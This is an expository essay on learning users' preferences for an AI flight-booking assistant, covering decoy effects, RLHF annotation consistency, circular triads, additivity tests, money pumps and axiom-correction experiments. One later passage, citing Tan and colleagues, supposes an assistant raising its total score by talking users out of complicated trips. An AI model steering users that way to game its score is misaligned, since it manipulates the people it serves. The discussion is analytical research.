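In a 1992 study, Itamar Simonson and Tversky offered people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36 percent took the pen. When they added a less attractive pen, only 2 percent chose it, but the elegant pen's share rose to 46 percent. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) describes the usual design, in which adding a decoy that is similar but inferior to one option, the target, leads people to choose the target over its competitor more often.

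This result contradicts any random utility model, not just Bradley–Terry. In such a model, a person chooses the elegant pen from the three options only if its utility, including noise, is higher than that of the money and the other pen, so they would also have chosen it without the other pen there. Adding an option can therefore never raise another option's share, however similar the options are. Nested logit handles near-duplicate flights, but it cannot represent the attraction effect.

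Suppose the assistant adds a flight that costs $320 and takes 5.5 hours to a menu with A ($300, 5 hours) and B ($400, 3 hours). All three leave at 10:00. The new flight is worse than A on both price and duration, but cheaper than B. If adding it leads the user to choose A, the assistant infers that price has a weight above 0.36. Adding a decoy slightly worse than B instead could lead the same user to choose B, and the assistant would infer a weight below 0.36. A travel website that controls the menu could therefore influence what the assistant learns about the user.

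The attraction effect has replicated less reliably than the other two. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argue that it may occur only when every attribute is represented by a number, as when a toaster oven has a durability of 7.2. They typically found no effect when people tasted drinks or judged hotel rooms from photographs. Joel Huber, who helped discover the effect, replied with colleagues that it should not appear if people already strongly prefer one option or do not notice that the decoy is inferior. Other researchers have reversed the effect by changing the layout. The effect remains a concern for the flight assistant because flight listings are mostly tables of numbers.

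### Whether the preference exists before the question

One response to these experiments is that people have stable preferences, but some questions distort their answers. If so, the learner should look for the question that distorts them least. Paul Slovic and others have argued instead that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations stand out. On this view, the choice and the price of a bet can both be honest answers, and neither reveals a ranking that existed beforehand. People may also answer without having any opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes. He found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related.

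The usual reply is that people have stable preferences about simple and familiar options. A traveller who has taken the same route fifty times probably knows whether the earlier flight is worth $50. The results with drinks and hotel photographs fit this reply, since people could judge those options more directly. Even in the pen experiment, the decoy moved the elegant pen's share by only ten points, so most people's choices may not have changed. But simplicity doesn't guarantee stable preferences, because people still reversed their preferences between Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets, which had only two outcomes each.

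Strong preferences also seem more stable than weak ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9 percent when they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly better". Random errors around a fixed preference could produce the same pattern, so changed answers alone do not show that people constructed their preferences.

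How a learner should treat inconsistent answers depends on what causes them. If someone picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts because different considerations come to mind, a random utility model can treat this as a weak preference for A. That interpretation makes less sense if the person has no preference, or if the answers follow the order of the options on the screen.

### Testing the data that trains chatbots

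In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of training chatbots on people's judgements. They sort responses into four categories. To illustrate them, they searched PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies from 1 to 100, and found 44 cases where someone had given identical replies to the same message ratings at least 15 points apart.

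| Category | What happened | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no preference but answered anyway | A greeting in reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person judged by whatever stood out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the reply or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message got 47 and 1 | 4 |
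| Genuine preference | The person had a real view, though not a settled one | A reply that agreed with a political statement got 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct preferences, fix the task where it causes artifacts, and train on genuine preferences. But they assigned the categories by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk counted as non-attitudes. The inconsistent ratings could have other explanations. For example, PRISM's participants often rated several replies side by side, so the same greeting may have scored lower next to a better one. Because the search covered only inconsistent ratings, the table does not show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

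The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to a chatbot was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar requests and judged three pairs to be equivalent apart from wording. On these pairs, 16.7 percent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

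That percentage depends on whether the requests really were equivalent. The average ratings of the two reactor requests differed by 15 points, so annotators may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers did not. For the pair about Goldman Sachs executives' education, which nearly everyone considered harmless, only 5 percent of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

### What the flipped labels show

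For the paper's best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected if the same number of that person's ratings were chosen at random. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated requests.

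They then split the annotators at the median ratio and simulated panels of five people, who labelled a request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority label on 18.6 percent of requests. In the detailed results, however, removing the less consistent half changed only 17 of the 150 labels, or 11 percent, compared with panels drawn from everyone. Removing the more consistent half instead changed 11 labels. The reported figure appears to add the two together, since 28 of 150 is about 18.7 percent.

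The less consistent half also gave lower harm ratings, by 13.2 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just random noise, because it accompanies more permissive judgements. But since the two halves are about the same size, removing one would move the overall average by only about half of that 13.2-point gap.

A high ratio also does not necessarily indicate a fault. Suppose one annotator rates every request about weapons 90, while another rates a history question 5 and a request for bomb-making instructions 95. The second annotator's ratings vary more within the theme, but they distinguish better between the requests. The measure does not distinguish this annotator from one who answers at random, so the flipped labels may have been correct.

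Some flips would occur even if the researchers removed people at random. If 60 percent of all annotators consider a request harmful, a random panel of five reaches the opposite verdict 32 percent of the time. PluriHarms contains many such close cases because Li and colleagues aimed to draw 64 percent of the requests from the middle three of eleven harm levels. A dataset of mostly clear cases would probably have fewer flips.

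Labels that did not flip may also be invalid. Both halves might respond to the same alarming word, or share an interpretation of "harmful" that the developer did not intend. Agreement between the halves shows only that a label does not depend on which half supplied it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a trained reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, so developers could not simply use those traits to screen annotators in advance.

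### Asking in more than one way

Repeating questions is the cheapest safeguard. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, preferably in a different session. They estimate that an annotator needs 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable consistency score. Repeating 5 percent of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. A flight assistant cannot ask one user that many extra questions at once, but it can spread them over several trips.

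Repeating a question will not reveal a bias that affects the answer in the same way each time, so the wording should vary too. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest writing equivalent versions of 10 to 15 percent of items and giving different versions to different annotators. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are not equivalent, because the second adds a requirement. For flights, the assistant can compare answers to "on time on 80 percent of days" with answers to "late on 20 percent of days". When it asks for a decision that matters, it can show both figures.

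The order of options and questions should also vary at random. Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 each pair of replies in both orders and recorded a tie if its answer flipped. The arrangement of questions also affects people's answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which annotators labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They marked 40.0 percent of tweets as offensive when both questions were on one screen, and 33.8 percent when the questions came in a particular order. Randomising the order stops the effect from always favouring the same answer, but it may still influence each individual answer.

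Other changes make the question easier to answer. Developers can replace a broad term such as "helpful" with separate questions about accuracy and completeness, and let annotators say they are unsure. The flight assistant can leave out flights that are worse than another in every respect, since they add nothing useful and may act as decoys. It should also ask questions that resemble the decision it has to make. If its job is to book one of two flights, asking the user to choose between them is more relevant than asking the user to put a price on each.

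Developers who use language models as annotators need to run these tests on the models themselves. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) found that the effects of task design differed in size and direction across seven models, and that the effects on people did not predict the effects on models. A model can repeat its answers almost perfectly under one design and still give different answers under another that is just as reasonable. Testing two designs can reveal this problem, but not how much the answers would vary across all the designs a developer might have chosen.

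## Checking a fitted model against one user's answers

A fitted utility function may predict a user's answers badly because the user makes mistakes, because their preferences are circular, or because the attributes interact in a way a sum can't represent. The audit below checks one user's choices for each of these problems. The user, flights and answers are fictional.

The assistant shows the user all 28 pairs of eight flights and asks which flight of each pair they would book. It then asks about the same 28 pairs again, in a different order and with the two flights in each pair swapped to the other's side of the screen. A flight gets a win each time the user picks it.

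| Flight | Price | Duration | Departure | Wins, round 1 | Wins, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | 3 hours | 10:00 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | $300 | 3 hours | 23:00 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | $350 | 3 hours | 10:00 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | $300 | 5 hours | 23:00 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | $300 | 5 hours | 10:00 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | $350 | 3 hours | 23:00 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | $350 | 5 hours | 23:00 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | $350 | 5 hours | 10:00 | 1 | 0 |

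The user gives the same answer both times for 22 of the 28 pairs, or roughly 80 percent.

### Estimating the error rate

Suppose the user has a fixed preference on every pair and picks the wrong flight with probability e each time, independently. Two answers to the same question then differ with probability 2e(1 − e), as in Birnbaum's true-and-error model. Setting this equal to 0.20 gives

e² − e + 0.10 = 0, so e = (1 − √0.6) / 2 ≈ 0.113.

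The error rate is taken to be 11 percent because the other solution, 0.887, would mean that the user is usually wrong. At that rate, even a model that matched the user's preferences exactly would predict only 89 percent of their answers, so the assistant should compare its model's accuracy with 89 percent, not 100.

This ceiling is only a rough estimate. Agreement on 22 of 28 pairs is compatible with a true agreement rate between about 60 and 90 percent, and therefore with an error rate between about 5 and 27 percent. Surveys often repeat only one or two questions, which is much less informative. Jonker, Roudijk and Maas, in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks in Discrete Choice Experiments*, found such questions unreliable for identifying careless respondents. A measure based on how well a fitted model predicts all of a person's choices did better in all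 but one scenario. A changed answer doesn't violate random utility theory, as *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* points out, so it is not a reason to reject the model.

Error rates also differ between questions. In *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009) had 127 students make each choice between gambles twice, with the positions swapped the second time. For one set of three gambles, 24 students reversed their choice on the first pair, 25 on the second and only 9 on the third, which implies error rates of 11, 11 and 4 percent. Unequal error rates lower the ceiling. If the flight user never made a mistake on half the pairs and changed 40 percent of their answers on the other half, the agreement rate would still be 80 percent, but the average error rate would be 14 percent and the ceiling 86 percent. The estimated error rate can also be too low,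 because a user who remembers a mistaken answer may repeat it.

### Counting circles

A circular triad is a set of three flights between which the user's choices run in a circle. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith showed in 1940 how to count circular triads from the numbers of wins. In a triad that isn't circular, exactly one flight beats both of the others. A flight with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of flights it beats. Subtracting these from the total number of triads leaves the circular ones:

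T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2.

Eight flights form 56 triads. In round 1 the sum is 21 + 10 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 1 = 50, so T is 56 − 50 = 6. In round 2, T is 1.

Six circles is about as many as the user's error rate predicts. Suppose the user ranks three flights in the order X, Y, Z. Their answers form a circle if only the answer on X and Z is wrong, with probability (1 − e)²e, or if only that answer is right, with probability e²(1 − e). These probabilities add up to e(1 − e), half the rate at which repeated answers differ, or 0.10. Across all sets of three flights, the expected number of circles is therefore 5.6. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) analyses this model, in which the better option wins every comparison with the same probability.

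A user who tossed a coin for every answer would produce 14 circles on average, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers on a triad are circular. The number of circles is highest when the wins are as equal as possible, with four flights on 4 wins and four on 3. The sum in Kendall's formula is then 4 × 6 + 4 × 3 = 36, and subtracting it from the 56 triads gives a maximum of 20 circles.

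| | Eight flights | Five flights |
|---|---|---|
| Triads | 56 | 10 |
| Expected circles with an error rate of 11% | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Expected circles from coin-tossing | 14 | 2.5 |
| Maximum number of circles | 20 | 5 |
| Chance of no circles from coin-tossing | 0.015% | 12% |

Coin-tossing produces six or fewer circles among eight flights only 2.3 percent of the time, so round 1 is good evidence that the user wasn't answering at random. With five flights, even a perfect ranking would be weak evidence of this, because coin-tossing produces one 12 percent of the time. The only unusual result from coin-tossing would be the maximum of five circles, which occurs in 24 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers, according to OEIS's *Number of n-node tournaments that have exactly five circular triads*.

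Kendall's coefficient of consistency, ζ = 1 − T/T_max, rescales the count so that 1 means no circles and 0 means the maximum number. Round 1 has a coefficient of 0.70. The coefficient can be misleading because coin-tossing doesn't average 0. It averages 0.30 with eight flights and 0.50 with five. In one of Kendall and Babington Smith's examples, a dog chose between six foods. The University of Tübingen's *Number of circular triads and coefficient of consistency* gives the dog 5 circles out of a possible 8 and a coefficient of 0.375, the same as the average for coin-tossing.

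Kendall's formula requires an answer on every pair and no ties. If the user can answer "equal", the maximum number of inconsistent triads among four options rises from 2 to 4, according to *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017). If the assistant has asked about only some pairs, chosen at random, it can still estimate the share of circular triads from the triads where it has all three answers. But with eight options, if it asks about each pair with probability 1/2, it will have all three answers for only about 7 of the 56 triads.

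### Checking whether the circles return

The number of circles is a poor test for real circular preferences. With an error rate of 11 percent, the count has a standard deviation of about 3.7, so a user with a fixed ranking could easily produce ten circles. A single mistake can also create several circles. Four of the six circles in round 1 include the choice of flight 8 over flight 4, and the other two include the choice of flight 5 over flight 2. The user reversed both choices in round 2, so none of the six circles returned.

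Asking the questions twice is more informative, because independent errors produce the same circle in both rounds with a chance of only 0.008 per triad, or an expected 0.45 repeated circles among 56 triads. A user whose preferences on three flights really were circular would show the circle in both rounds about half the time. If a circle appears twice, the assistant can ask about the three pairs again. A real circle returns 70 percent of the time, and one caused by errors at most 9 percent. In Birnbaum and Schmidt's first set of choices, 9 of the 127 students chose in a circle, but only 2 repeated it when the positions were swapped.

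A user whose choices contain few circles may still lack a stable ranking. Someone with no ranking might compare two flights by recalling one past trip on each and picking the flight with the better trip. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, prove that this procedure produces a circle on any three options at most 8/27 of the time, or about 30 percent.

A user could also follow a different ranking each day. Their answers would then contain no circles within a day, but many would change between days. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, therefore recommend separately measuring consistency within a run and between runs. They had three small language models compare homeless households and emergency patients by urgency. On all four data sets, Llama's answers were the least circular, but Qwen's rankings agreed best between runs.

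### Splitting margins into scores and a circle

Counting wins ignores how strong each preference is. Suppose the assistant also asks how large a discount on the less preferred flight of a pair would make the two equally good. The table gives the user's answers for flights 2 to 5, with a minus sign where the row's flight is the less preferred one.

| | Over 2 | Over 3 | Over 4 | Over 5 | Average |
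|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 2 | 0 | $15 | $5 | $40 | $15 |
| Flight 3 | −$15 | 0 | $20 | $35 | $10 |
| Flight 4 | −$5 | −$20 | 0 | $25 | $0 |
| Flight 5 | −$40 | −$35 | −$25 | 0 | −$25 |

If one score per flight explained all the margins, the margins would add up along a chain. Flight 2 beats flight 3 by $15 and flight 3 beats flight 4 by $20, so flight 2 should beat flight 4 by $35, but the user's margin is only $5. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, split a table of such margins into differences between scores and a cyclic remainder. When the table is complete, the row averages are the scores that minimize the squared error.

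| Pair | Margin | Difference in scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 over 3 | $15 | $5 | $10 |
| 3 over 4 | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| 2 over 4 | $5 | $15 | −$10 |
| 2 over 5 | $40 | $40 | 0 |
| 3 over 5 | $35 | $35 | 0 |
| 4 over 5 | $25 | $25 | 0 |

The remainder is a cycle in which flight 2 beats flight 3, flight 3 beats flight 4, and flight 4 beats flight 2, each by $10. The sum of squares for the scores' part and the sum for the remainder always add up to the sum for the original margins. Here, 3,800 + 300 = 4,100, so the scores explain 93 percent of the total.

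The margins still rank the four flights consistently. They would become circular only if the remainder exceeded $15 on each of the three pairs. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) also distinguishes cyclicality from intransitivity, since preferences can have a cyclic part and still be transitive.

The remainder may also be noise. The six margins have three degrees of freedom for the scores and three for circles, so independent errors with standard deviation σ add 3σ² to the squared remainder on average. If repeated questions show that σ is about $10, errors alone would produce an average squared remainder of about 300, the same as this user's.

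This method needs graded margins to be useful. If the assistant records each choice between the eight flights as +1 or −1, the squared remainder is always 7 + T out of 28, so it adds no information beyond Kendall's count, T. Even when the choices fit a ranking perfectly, a quarter of the total is unexplained, because flight 1 has the same recorded margin over flight 8 as over flight 2.

### Testing for additivity

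So far the answers look like a single ranking with some errors, but even a perfectly consistent ranking may not fit an additive utility. The linear-programming test for additivity would reject the 56 answers as a set because the user contradicted themselves on six pairs. The assistant therefore applies the test only to the 22 pairs with the same answer in both rounds, and several of those answers conflict.

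| Choice in both rounds | Conflicting choice in both rounds |
|---|---|
| Flight 3 over 5: pays $50 more to save two hours at 10:00 | Flight 4 over 6: does not pay $50 more to save two hours at 23:00 |
| Flight 1 over 2: prefers 10:00 for a $300 flight of 3 hours | Flight 4 over 5: prefers 23:00 for a $300 flight of 5 hours |
| Flight 3 over 6: prefers 10:00 for a $350 flight of 3 hours | Flight 7 over 8: prefers 23:00 for a $350 flight of 5 hours |

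In the first row, both flights in each choice leave at the same time, so the term for departure time cancels. The first choice then requires the two hours to be worth more than the $50, and the second requires them to be worth less, so no additive utility fits both.

Errors are unlikely to explain the conflicts. If both preferences were equally likely beforehand, the chance that two matching answers are both wrong is e²/(e² + (1 − e)²), or 1.6 percent. The chance that at least one of the two choices in the first row is wrong is therefore about 3 percent. The assistant searched many answers for a conflict, which makes a chance finding more likely. But the three conflicts share no answers, so at least three choices would have to be wrong. A simpler explanation for all three is that duration matters less to this user overnight, when they can sleep.

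### Comparing the models on new choices

The additive model needs three numbers, for the $50 saving, the two-hour saving and the earlier departure. The interaction model needs a fourth, because it has separate values for the two-hour saving by day and by night. The interaction model can always fit the old answers at least as well as the additive model, so a fair comparison requires choices that were not used to fit either model. If the assistant holds back some of the original pairs for this, it has to hold back both answers to each pair.

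Suppose it instead fits both models to the 56 answers and then asks about 40 new pairs, with prices and durations in the same ranges.

| | Interaction model right | Interaction model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model right | 28 | 3 | 31 |
| Additive model wrong | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 35 | 5 | 40 |

The interaction model predicts 88 percent of the answers, which is close to the ceiling, and the additive model predicts 78 percent. But the models disagree on only ten pairs, and the interaction model is right on seven of them. If the two models were equally good, the interaction model would still be right on seven or more of the ten 17 percent of the time.

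To settle this, the assistant can ask ten new questions on which the models disagree. Random questions would be less efficient, because the models agree on three quarters of them. If the interaction model predicts nine of the ten answers correctly, chance is a poor explanation, because two equally good models would produce such a result only 1 percent of the time. If a user's preferences matched the interaction model and their error rate was 11 percent, we would expect about nine of their answers to match its predictions.

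The ceiling also helps judge published models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a weighted sum of features to predict which of two chatbot replies people strongly preferred, and was right for 72.8 percent of choices by people outside its training data. People repeated only 73.9 percent of such preferences three days later. If every change was an independent error, the ceiling is about 85 percent, roughly 12 points above the model's accuracy. Interactions between features could explain some of this gap, as could differences between people, since the model uses the same weights for everyone.

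### From symptom to model

Researchers rarely run all these checks. In *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, Johnson, Yang and Reed found that only three of the data summaries they collected included a test of transitivity, and that tests with repeated questions had the most failures. A failed check can have an innocent explanation. In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues recommend treating a failure as an unexpected answer to investigate further. For example, a user who always takes the cheapest flight may care mainly about price, or may be avoiding the effort of comparing anything else.

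The table lists a follow-up question for each symptom and what to change if the answer confirms the likely cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming question | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers change, mostly between flights with similar scores | Random error | Ask about the same pair again with the positions swapped | Keep the utility function and fit the noise |
| Answers change between very different flights | The user cannot compare them | Offer "equal" and "cannot say" as answers | Use a range of weights instead of one |
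| A circle appears once | One or two mistakes | Ask about the three pairs again | None |
| The same circle keeps returning | The user weighs differences attribute by attribute | Show each flight separately, then ask again | Score pairs of flights |
| Answers agree within a session but not between sessions | The purpose of the trip has changed | "What is this trip for?" | Fit a separate utility function for each purpose |
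| The ranking is consistent but no sum fits | Attributes interact | Repeat a price–duration trade-off at another departure time | Add a joint term for the interacting attributes |
| The user always picks the best level of one attribute | Absolute priority, or a shortcut | Offer a very large saving for a slightly worse level | If the user refuses, compare that attribute first |
| Choices and stated prices rank flights differently | The question format affects the answer | Ask for a direct choice between the same flights | Fit each format separately and use choices to book |
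| Every model predicts far below the ceiling | An attribute is missing | "Why did you pick this one?" | Add the attribute and fit again |

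## Correcting the user or changing the model

Suppose repeated questions confirm that the flight user prefers J to H, K to J and H to K. The assistant can help the user revise these circular preferences or use a model that can represent them. It faces the same decision when a user can't compare two flights, or when their choices violate independence. The right decision depends on whether people ought to satisfy the axioms, and on what this user wants.

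### The money pump

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had the idea behind the best-known argument that preferences ought to be transitive. Suppose the user holds a ticket for H, and the airline offers swaps for a $5 fee, refunding or charging any difference in fare. Under the user's earlier scoring rule, J is better than H by about $7, K is better than J by about $7, and H is better than K by about $13. The user will therefore pay $5 to swap H for J, $5 to swap J for K, and $5 to swap K for H.

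| Swap | Ticket the user now holds | Total fees |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | H | $0 |
| H for J | J | $5 |
| J for K | K | $10 |
| K for H | H | $15 |

After three swaps, the user has the original ticket and $15 less. Ten rounds would cost $150, and the user would still prefer the next swap to stopping.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the money-pump argument assumes that options can be combined with money and that each preferred swap is worth some fee. Critics reply that a person's preferences over tickets need not carry over so simply to tickets combined with fees. Most people would also notice that they were back where they started. A program might not, so an assistant that automatically rebooks whenever the user prefers the new flight could lose money this way.

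A circle is a problem even without any swaps, because the user can't use it to choose among the three flights. But Hansson (1996) argues in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference* that preferences can guide a single choice without being complete or transitive. If the user prefers a fourth flight to H, J and K, they can book it and ignore the circle. Hansson derives completeness and transitivity only by also assuming that the same preferences must guide choices from every smaller menu, such as the flights left after one sells out.

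### Using one ranking as an approximation

A designer can fit a single ranking without believing that the user ought to have one. For this user, the error is small. If the ranking puts H or J first and the assistant books that flight, the user would prefer another flight on this menu by about $7, which may be less than the user would pay to avoid answering more questions. If the ranking puts K first, the difference is about $13.

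Exact consistency with the axioms may also be impractical to compute. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no practical amount of computation produces choices that satisfy the axioms. Even a designer who accepts the axioms as norms may therefore have to settle for approximate consistency.

An approximation that makes a small error on one menu can make a large one on another. The safety-first user's weight of 700 per star ranked the original flights correctly, but led the assistant to book a less safe flight when a new flight was added. A designer who relies on an approximation has to keep checking it as the menu changes.

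### Refusing to go backwards

Incomplete preferences also allow a money pump. Take the user who gives price a weight between 0.2 and 0.6 and can't rank flight B, at $400, against flight A, at $300. If A+ is flight A at $290, the user prefers A+ to A but can't rank B against either.

1. The user holds A+ and swaps it for B, since neither is better.
2. The user then swaps B for A, since neither of those is better.

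The user now has the original flight but has paid $10 more for it. The airline can repeat the trick with A at $310, $320 and so on up to $370. At $380, B is better at every weight the user considers reasonable, so the user keeps B. The pump can therefore cost this user at most $80, whereas circular preferences put no limit on the loss. The user with incomplete preferences can also decline every swap without going against any preference.

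A user can avoid even the $80 loss by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up. After giving up A+, the user refuses A and keeps B. Tan and colleagues credit this reply to Thornley and report that Petersen developed it into a formal rule that protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

The main objection is that the policy makes choices depend on the past. If two users with identical tastes both hold B, the policy allows only the one who never had A+ to accept A. Gustafsson, who gives the fullest version of the money-pump argument for completeness, relies on the principle that what is rational now depends only on what can still happen. Tan and colleagues think the reply gives us reason to doubt that principle.

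The same policy would stop the circular user's losses. After paying $5 to swap H for J, the user would refuse K, because K is worse than H. But the user prefers K to J, so the policy makes them turn down a swap they want. The user with incomplete preferences gives up nothing by refusing A, since they don't prefer it to B.

According to Tan and colleagues, many decision theorists require only that a person's preferences can be extended to a coherent complete ranking. The user with the range of weights meets this requirement, because any weight from 0.2 to 0.6 would produce such a ranking. The user with circular preferences doesn't, because no ranking can contain all three.

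If incomplete preferences can be rational, the assistant needs to know why the user can't decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in preferences that have one correct resolution, gaps that a person could resolve in several ways, and gaps that nobody can resolve. If a user is torn between a cheap flight and a friend's wedding, more facts may not help, and the assistant shouldn't settle the matter by fitting a weight that trades one off against the other.

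### Whether preferences are the right target

Tan and colleagues argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a record of choices leaves those reasons out. Suppose two users both choose an overnight flight, one to avoid a hotel bill and the other to be home for a child's breakfast. If the airline cancels the flight, the first may want the cheapest replacement and the second the earliest arrival, but an assistant that knows only their choices could not tell which user wants which.

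They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person judges the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where possible, and then acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete. The assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on.

Tan and colleagues also warn about systems that maximise a total score across different situations. Suppose a travel assistant typically scores 0.9 on simple trips and 0.6 on complicated ones. It can raise its total by talking the user out of complicated trips, even if its score for each trip perfectly matches the user's preferences. Tan and colleagues suggest giving the system preferences only between outcomes within a situation, not between situations, but acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this at scale.

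The case for preferences is strongest for narrow tasks. Tan and colleagues accept that people are usually willing to trade their values off within a single context, and that a utility function can then represent their preferences. This is often true of a choice between two flights. A good travel assistant also has to find out which flight its user wants, so preferences remain important evidence even if they are not the final target. Negotiating standards also involves asking people for judgements, which can be as incomplete or sensitive to wording as their choices between flights. These arguments are less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, which may have to weigh a cheap ticket against a promise to a friend.

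### What people change when they see the conflict

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against their answers to Allais-type choices, and few people changed their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, instead asked people about the axioms as general rules before showing them any conflict between the axioms and their choices.

The 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, first saw rules drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or make it themselves, and these decisions could determine their payments. For example, if someone selected transitivity and then chose lottery A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for them. The list also included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would choose C over A in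 this case, to detect people who would accept any rule.

Participants then made 33 lottery choices, many of them designed to produce violations. Finally, the researchers showed them each rule they had selected beside any of their choices that broke it. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

On average, about 85 percent of participants selected each axiom and 11 percent selected its opposite. Participants who had selected an axiom were no more likely to follow it, violating it 30 percent of the time compared with 24 percent for the others. The table shows what participants did when their choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected.

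| Axiom | Selected it | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same lottery when asked again | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: keep the choice when another lottery leaves the menu | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: keep the choice when a shared part changes | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
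| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: choose the lottery with better chances at every prize level | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

The totals depend on the mix of questions, since dominance produced 194 of the 468 conflicts. If each axiom counted equally, people would have changed their choices to fit the axiom 57 percent of the time. Tiredness may explain some of the unresolved conflicts. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts per person, people left 33 percent of their first conflicts with an axiom unresolved, but 65 percent of their last.

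Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices as corrected mistakes. But people also changed their choices to fit the opposite rules in 20 percent of 124 conflicts. In an online follow-up with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite equally often. For independence, the changes may show only that people tend to go along with a rule they are shown.

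Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time, allowing for each person having given several answers. Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were the only axioms for which people changed their choices significantly more often to follow the axiom than to follow its opposite. The test gave little evidence about consistency, because only 5 percent of participants had selected its opposite.

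Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. People who had selected and violated the axiom corrected 21 percent of their violations on average, compared with 7 percent for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory data, the averages were 71 and 17 percent. The effect is therefore real for this axiom but may be much smaller outside the laboratory. In the new experiment, 51 percent of people also selected the opposite rule, so many may not have understood the task.

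Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in another experiment, reported in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They removed the opposite rules and called the axioms "choice assistants". They chose lotteries for which someone might break an axiom to avoid regret, and let people revise all their answers about an axiom together. They counted a violation as intentional if the person rejected the axiom at the end and still violated it, and as a mistake if the person accepted the axiom and corrected their choices. Among the clear cases from 237 people, 70 percent were intentional.

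| Axiom | Intentional violations, everyone | Only people who first selected the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency (for equivalent lotteries) | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

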